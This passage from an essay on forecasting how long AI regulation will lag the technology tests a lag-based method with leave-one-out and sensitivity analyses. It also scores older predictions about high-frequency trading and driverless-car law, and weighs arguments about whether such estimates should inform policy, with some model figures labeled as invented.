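The error comes from mixing the two standards. Suppose a forecaster keeps the strict historical lags but counts the EU's Act and the three state laws as four new responses, with no extra years of waiting. The five-year chance after two quiet years then rises from 9.9 to 11.4 percent with full history, and from 9.5 to 26 percent with discounted history. Misclassifying new laws therefore affects the forecast much more when the past gets little weight. Counting the three states separately would be doubtful anyway, since they used the same template.

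The EU's high-risk rules are the hardest to classify. If they apply on schedule, about 20 months after the café opened, they will give authorities powers over AI systems that hire workers or assess credit. The timing is close to the two years in the example, so for those decisions a forecaster who discounts the history could reasonably move to about 13.6 percent for an American rule. The EU, like the United States, would still have no rule for purchases, ordinary prices and contracts. With no rule in either jurisdiction after two years each, the same forecaster's estimate would be 9.3 percent.

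## Testing the forecast and deciding what to use it for

The earliest deadline for the three forecast questions is the end of 2030, so nobody can score the answers soon. A forecaster can test the method before then by using it to predict regulatory lags that have already ended.

### Predicting each known lag from the others

In a leave-one-out test, the forecaster predicts each lag from the others, as Flyvbjerg and colleagues did for the costs of Hong Kong's road projects. The table shows the results for the eight American lags that illustrated the four classes. These lags are real, but their start dates follow different rules. Each prediction is the median of a lognormal distribution fitted to the other seven lags, and each interval should contain the actual lag 80 percent of the time.

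| Case left out | Actual lag in years | Predicted lag | 80% predictive interval | Inside the interval? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trusts | 8 | 43 | 14 to 136 | No |
| Mutual funds | 16 | 39 | 9 to 162 | Yes |
| Aviation | 23 | 37 | 8 to 165 | Yes |
| Over-the-counter derivatives | 29 | 36 | 8 to 163 | Yes |
| Asbestos in workplaces | 44 | 34 | 7 to 153 | Yes |
| Railroads | 57 | 33 | 7 to 143 | Yes |
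| PFAS in drinking water | 73 | 31 | 8 to 132 | Yes |
| Securities | 143 | 29 | 9 to 93 | No |

The intervals contained six of the eight lags (75 percent), and wider 95 percent intervals would have contained all eight. This is weak evidence that the intervals are the right width, because intervals that contain only half of all lags in the long run would still contain at least six out of eight about 14 percent of the time.

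The single-number predictions were poor, missing by a factor of 2.3 on average. Trusts had the shortest lag but got the longest prediction, because leaving out the shortest lag raises the average used to predict it. Predicting each lag from the other member of its class was no better, missing by a factor of 2.5 on average.

Without the two New Deal cases, securities and mutual funds, the other six lags give an interval of 9 to 112 years, which contains the mutual fund lag but not the securities lag.

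A leave-one-out test also lets the forecaster use a rule issued in 2024 to predict the railroads' lag. A fairer test uses only the lags that had ended when the new capability appeared. Five of the eight had ended by 1951, when industry began using PFAS, and a forecast based on them would have been 30 years instead of the actual 73. Six had ended by 1981, the start date for derivatives, and the forecast would have been 32 years, close to the actual 29.

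None of these tests can detect survivorship bias, because an open lag has no outcome to compare with the prediction.

### Changing the start, the end and the class

A sensitivity test checks whether a conclusion still holds under other reasonable choices. The table shows this test for the claim that a lag will probably exceed ten years, using railroad rates, securities, derivatives and aviation. It leaves out cases that lack one of the dates.

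| Start | End | Lags over ten years |
|---|---|---|
| Capability in use | First state law | 0 of 2 |
| Capability in use | National law | 4 of 4 |
| Capability in use | Working enforcement | 4 of 4 |
| Trigger | National law | 0 of 3 |
| Trigger | Working enforcement | 1 of 3 |

The claim holds whether the lag ends with a statute or with working enforcement. It fails if any state law counts as the end of the lag, or if the lag is measured from the trigger. Changing the reference class matters less. Seven of the eight lags in the leave-one-out test exceed ten years, and the exception, trusts, is a new corporate form.

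AI-run organizations are in use, but there has been no clear trigger yet, so the rows that measure the wait from use apply to them for now. The wait after a trigger should be shorter, although the figures for triggers come only from crises that led to a law.

### How the 2013 notes have held up

In June 2013, Branwen predicted that there would be no significant regulation of high-frequency trading for years to come, and this was right in the United States. Congress has still passed no statute on it, and in 2020 the Commodity Futures Trading Commission withdrew a 2015 proposal that would have required some high-frequency traders to register.

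For Europe, the forecast's score depends on whether the end point is the law's adoption or the date it took effect. The EU adopted its law on algorithmic trading in 2014, less than a year after the prediction, but the law took effect only in January 2018. It then applied in London too, where Branwen had expected resistance to succeed.

"Significant" and "for years" are too vague to tell whether the forecast came true. According to Open Philanthropy's *How accurate do long-range (≥10yr) forecasts tend to be*, old long-range forecasts are often this imprecise, which makes them difficult to assess. Some are easier to check, such as a 1980 forecast that the world would have 6.35 billion people in 2000. The actual figure was about 6.1 billion.

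The notes also gave no probabilities, which a Brier score requires:

Brier score = (forecast − outcome)²

The outcome is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't, so a perfect score is 0 and a forecast of 50 percent always scores 0.25. Suppose Branwen had given a 90 percent chance that no federal statute on high-frequency trading would be in force by June 2018, and the same chance for the EU. The American forecast would have scored 0.01 and the European one 0.81. Their average is 0.41, which is worse than the 0.25 from answering 50 percent to both.

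The notes' main claim is that an AI takeoff could last five years or more without meaningful political control. No single outcome can refute this claim, because it is only about what could happen.

### Driverless-car law since 2011

The notes contain no dated prediction about driverless cars, but their general view implies that federal rules would be slow to arrive. The cars were also slow to arrive. In 2012 Google's co-founder Sergey Brin expected them to be available to the public within five years, but Waymo, which grew out of Google's project, opened its fully driverless taxi service to the public in Phoenix in 2020.

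The House of Representatives passed a bill on driverless cars in September 2017. In March 2018 an Uber test car killed a pedestrian, Elaine Herzberg, in Tempe, Arizona. The Senate let its version of the bill lapse at the end of that year, even though the death looked like the kind of event that triggers legislation. A historian working backwards from statutes would miss this case because no statute resulted.

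Regulators with existing powers moved faster. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration, which could already order recalls, told companies in 2021 to report crashes involving automated driving. In October 2023 a robotaxi run by Cruise dragged a pedestrian in San Francisco. California suspended Cruise's driverless permits three weeks later.

By 2026, the federal government was moving both to add and to relax rules for autonomous vehicles. Claims Journal's *US Takes Aim at Autonomous Car Mishaps in Safety Rulemaking Push* (2026) reports that the Trump administration was developing safety requirements for how these vehicles behave on the road. Law360's *NHTSA Floats Rule Nixing Brake Pedals In Autonomous Vehicles* reports that the Transportation Department has also proposed dropping the brake-pedal requirement for highly automated cars. In Branwen's terms, the industry faces a lag in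 rules on its cars' behavior and a delay where old rules block new designs.

A federal bill introduced in July would set national procedures for robotaxis that encounter emergency crews. Maxwell (2026) links the bill to incidents in which Waymo cars delayed emergency responders and drove through construction zones (*San Mateo Congressman Introduces Federal Bill Regulating Robotaxis During Emergencies*). More than half the states have laws on autonomous vehicles, but federal regulators have not set clear national safety rules (Land Line, *Autonomous trucks are hitting the road. Are the laws ready?*). In October, Aued (2026) still described cities and states as "filling the void" (*Tuesday's Headlines Do the Robot*).

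| End point | Date | Years since the 2005 desert race |
|---|---|---|
| First state law (Nevada) | 2011 | 6 |
| Federal order to report crashes | 2021 | 16 |
| National safety rules on driving behavior | In development in 2026 | At least 21 |

If the lag ends when an agency has the power to order changes, it is zero, because the federal agency could already order recalls before 2005. The case partly supports Bennett Moses's view that existing law often applies to new technology. But despite the agency's general recall powers, companies did not have to report crashes routinely until it issued its order.

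Some lawmakers are trying to regulate driverless cars before they arrive. Ohio's House Bill 1034 would require ride companies to carry $1 million of insurance and the cars to pull over or stop safely if their systems fail. A personal-injury lawyer quoted in News 5 Cleveland's *Ohio lawmakers push to get ahead of driverless car regulations* supports the bill but thinks it is more about legalizing the cars than protecting people they might injure.

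Fox 5 DC's *Updated DC bill aims to regulate autonomous vehicles by 2028* reports that Councilmember Charles Allen wanted to avoid repeating the arrival of Uber and Lyft, which began operating in Washington, D.C., without any regulations. His bill would have allowed up to 800 robotaxis. Fox 5 DC's *Legislation to bring autonomous vehicles to DC fails* reports that a committee rejected it in November 2026. Recording this as a failure to regulate would be a mistake, because it left in place a stricter law that allows tests only with a human safety driver.

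### What a few correct predictions prove

Suppose a forecaster counts the slow American responses on trading and on driverless cars as two successes for the view that regulation is slow. If each outcome had a 90 percent chance under that view and a 60 percent chance under a rival view, the two successes multiply the odds in favor of the first view by (0.9 / 0.6)² = 2.25. If the forecaster started at even odds, they should now give the first view a 69 percent chance. A third such success would raise this to 77 percent.

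That is a modest gain, and it assumes the outcomes are independent, although both depended on the same Congress. Two successes out of two are also compatible, at the usual 95 percent level, with a method that fails up to 78 percent of the time. "No new law" is an easy prediction over a short period, because most years pass without one.

A reader of the 2013 notes predicted faster regulation, doubting that rules for consumer drones would take 20 years to stabilize, as aviation's had. Branwen replied that the count should start before consumer sales, with major military use. The Federal Aviation Administration's general rules for small commercial drones took effect in 2016, about six years after camera drones reached ordinary shops. Despite Branwen's objection, this is a case of fairly quick regulation, and a fair test of the view that regulation is slow has to include it.

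### Political forecasts over 25 years

*Long‐range subjective‐probability forecasts of slow‐motion variables in world politics* (Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues, 2024) scored forecasts from 1988 and 1997 about which countries would become declared nuclear powers and which borders would change over the next 5, 10 and 25 years. The researchers chose subjects that change slowly, but not so slowly that the answer was obvious. Over 25 years, countries became declared nuclear powers in 5 of 42 cases, and borders changed in 9 of 40.

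| Subject | Experts' average Brier score | Non-experts' average Brier score |
|---|---|---|
| Nuclear proliferation | 0.034 | 0.057 |
| Borders and secession | 0.097 | 0.092 |

In Tetlock's *Exploring the limits on Meliorism*, experts on nuclear weapons forecast more accurately than both non-experts and a formula that assigned every country the true rate of change, which nobody could have known in advance. The paper calls this the surprise finding. Experts on borders did no better than non-experts. Accuracy fell over longer time horizons on both subjects, and error grew about 2.5 times as fast for borders.

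The study had only 13 forecasters in 1988, including four nuclear experts, and only 34 in 1997. They worked quickly and could answer only in steps of ten percentage points, so 65 percent of their answers were zero. Tetlock and colleagues present the study as a starting point for further work.

Regulatory lags resemble these subjects because a law is unlikely in any one year. Tetlock and colleagues warn that people often combine such annual risks incorrectly, by adding or averaging them. At the invented hazard rate of 2.1 percent a year, the chance of regulation within 25 years is 41 percent. Adding the annual risks would give 52 percent, and averaging them would give 2.1 percent.

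Tetlock's earlier research, which is more directly relevant, found that experts had trouble beating simple extrapolation from past rates when they forecast policy changes, leader turnover and economic indicators up to five years ahead. This favors starting a forecast of AI law from past lags rather than from a specialist's impression of Congress.

Most published forecasts about AI are about what the systems will be able to do, so they provide little track record for judging forecasts of AI legislation. Any new forecast needs to separate the chance that a particular bill passes from the chance that Congress passes any law on the subject. Members of Congress introduced more than 150 railroad bills before one became the Interstate Commerce Act, so a forecaster could have given each bill less than a 1 percent chance and still expected a law eventually. A forecast about the FRONTIER Act alone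 is therefore weak evidence of whether Congress will regulate AI by 2035.

### Whether such estimates belong in policy

In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, Narayanan and Kapoor (2024) argue that governments should not rely on estimates of the chance that AI will cause human extinction. A government must justify restricting people's freedom, and a probability can't justify that without evidence to support it. The evidence could be a record of similar events, a reliable theory, or a forecaster's record of success, but they argue that all three are missing for extinction.

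Their main example is a 2022 forecasting tournament. The median estimate of the chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100 was 3 percent among AI experts and 0.38 percent among experienced forecasters. Even after participants had spent months trying to persuade one another, a high estimate from the AI experts was at least 100 times a low one from the forecasters.

They also show why track records can't settle the matter. If one forecaster always gives the true probability, and another knows it too but never answers below 1 percent, it would take on the order of a hundred million or a trillion forecasts, depending on the scoring rule, to show reliably that the first is better.

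This argument applies less strongly to regulatory lags. Many capabilities have completed lags, and the class averages given earlier range from 12 to 86 years. Regulation is also common enough for forecasting skill to be detectable. A researcher would need about 90 independent cases to distinguish a true ten-year chance of 19 percent from one of 30 percent, by a standard calculation that allows a 5 percent risk of a false positive and a 20 percent risk of missing the difference. Historians have far fewer cases, but they could collect more.

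Narayanan and Kapoor accept forecasts of AI milestones, but they also warn that the way a milestone is defined can make a forecast meaningless. Forecasters on the website Metaculus gave a 96 percent chance that machines would match human intelligence before 2040, but the definition they used was based on exams in mathematics, physics and computer science. A forecast of "AI regulation by 2035" would be just as misleading if a state reporting law were enough to make it true.

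Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell (2025) argue in *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* that industries have long used calls for better evidence to postpone regulation. In 1965, a doctor told Congress to take no action on tobacco without "reasonably positive evidence". Congress required warning labels on cigarette packs that year, but did not give the Food and Drug Administration authority over tobacco until 2009.

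Casper and colleagues chose their examples, including fossil fuels and acid rain, knowing that the warnings had proved right. Hansen and Tickner found only four regulatory false alarms in 88 claimed cases. That gives Casper and colleagues some support, but it doesn't show how often a request for more evidence was reasonable.

More usefully, Casper and colleagues argue that whether weak evidence justifies delay depends on the type of rule. Weak evidence can be a reason to postpone substantive rules, which limit what a developer can do with an AI system. But it is a reason to adopt process rules, which govern how developers work, for example by making them register systems, assess risks and report incidents, because these rules produce the missing information. The paper lists 15 such measures. By its count, the EU had fully adopted nine of them as of February 2025, and the United States had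 adopted one.

In California, for example, Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047 in 2024, saying that regulation had to rest on empirical evidence. The bill would have required developers of the largest AI models to be able to shut them down. A year later he signed SB 53, which mainly requires disclosure. His demand for evidence may have helped delay regulation by a year, but it also led to a law that will produce some of that evidence.

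The two sides agree more on practical measures than on the value of forecasts. Narayanan and Kapoor want policies that suit a range of risk estimates and help even if the risk is negligible. A reader replied that the policies should also help if the risk is high. Inexpensive reporting rules could help in both cases, while a ban on AI-run organizations would probably not help if the risk is negligible.

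### Decisions that do and do not need a date

A forecast with a wide interval is enough to justify preparing powers before a trigger. Suppose a small inspection unit costs $10 million a year and would be useful only after a serious failure. If such failures come once every 20 years on average, the unit pays for itself if it prevents $200 million of harm each time. If they come once a century, it has to prevent $1 billion. Preventing a loss the size of Knight Capital's, which was more than $440 million, would justify the unit at the first rate but not the second. In this invented example, a legislature could decide whether to fund the unit without knowing the year of the failure.

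Requiring AI-run organizations to keep logs of their decisions would also be useful whether a dedicated agency is created in five years or fifty. If they don't keep logs, a new regulator cannot recover the missing records afterwards. Such requirements can take years to put into effect. American trading firms began reporting to the consolidated audit trail eight years after the SEC ordered it.

The forecast also bears on proposals to stop states from regulating AI. In 2025 the House passed a ten-year moratorium on most state AI laws, and the Senate removed it by 99 votes to 1. In the invented model, Congress takes an average of 25 years to act at the usual pace and seven if events move ten times faster. Either way, a moratorium without a federal law would leave years with no new rules from either level of government. The forecast can't show whether that gap would do more harm than differing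 state laws.

Past lags cannot predict a date precisely enough for decisions that depend on one. At a constant hazard rate of 2.1 percent a year, an American rule is more likely in the next five years than in any later five-year period, but the chance is still only 10 percent. An investor who picked any single five-year period would probably be wrong.

A company should not plan on ten years without a regulator. Based on the 40 invented cases, the estimated chance of a law in that time is 19 percent, but it rises to 92 percent if events move ten times faster and harms stay visible. A safety team that postponed its own controls because it expected no law for decades would be taking the same risk, and other people would bear much of the loss.
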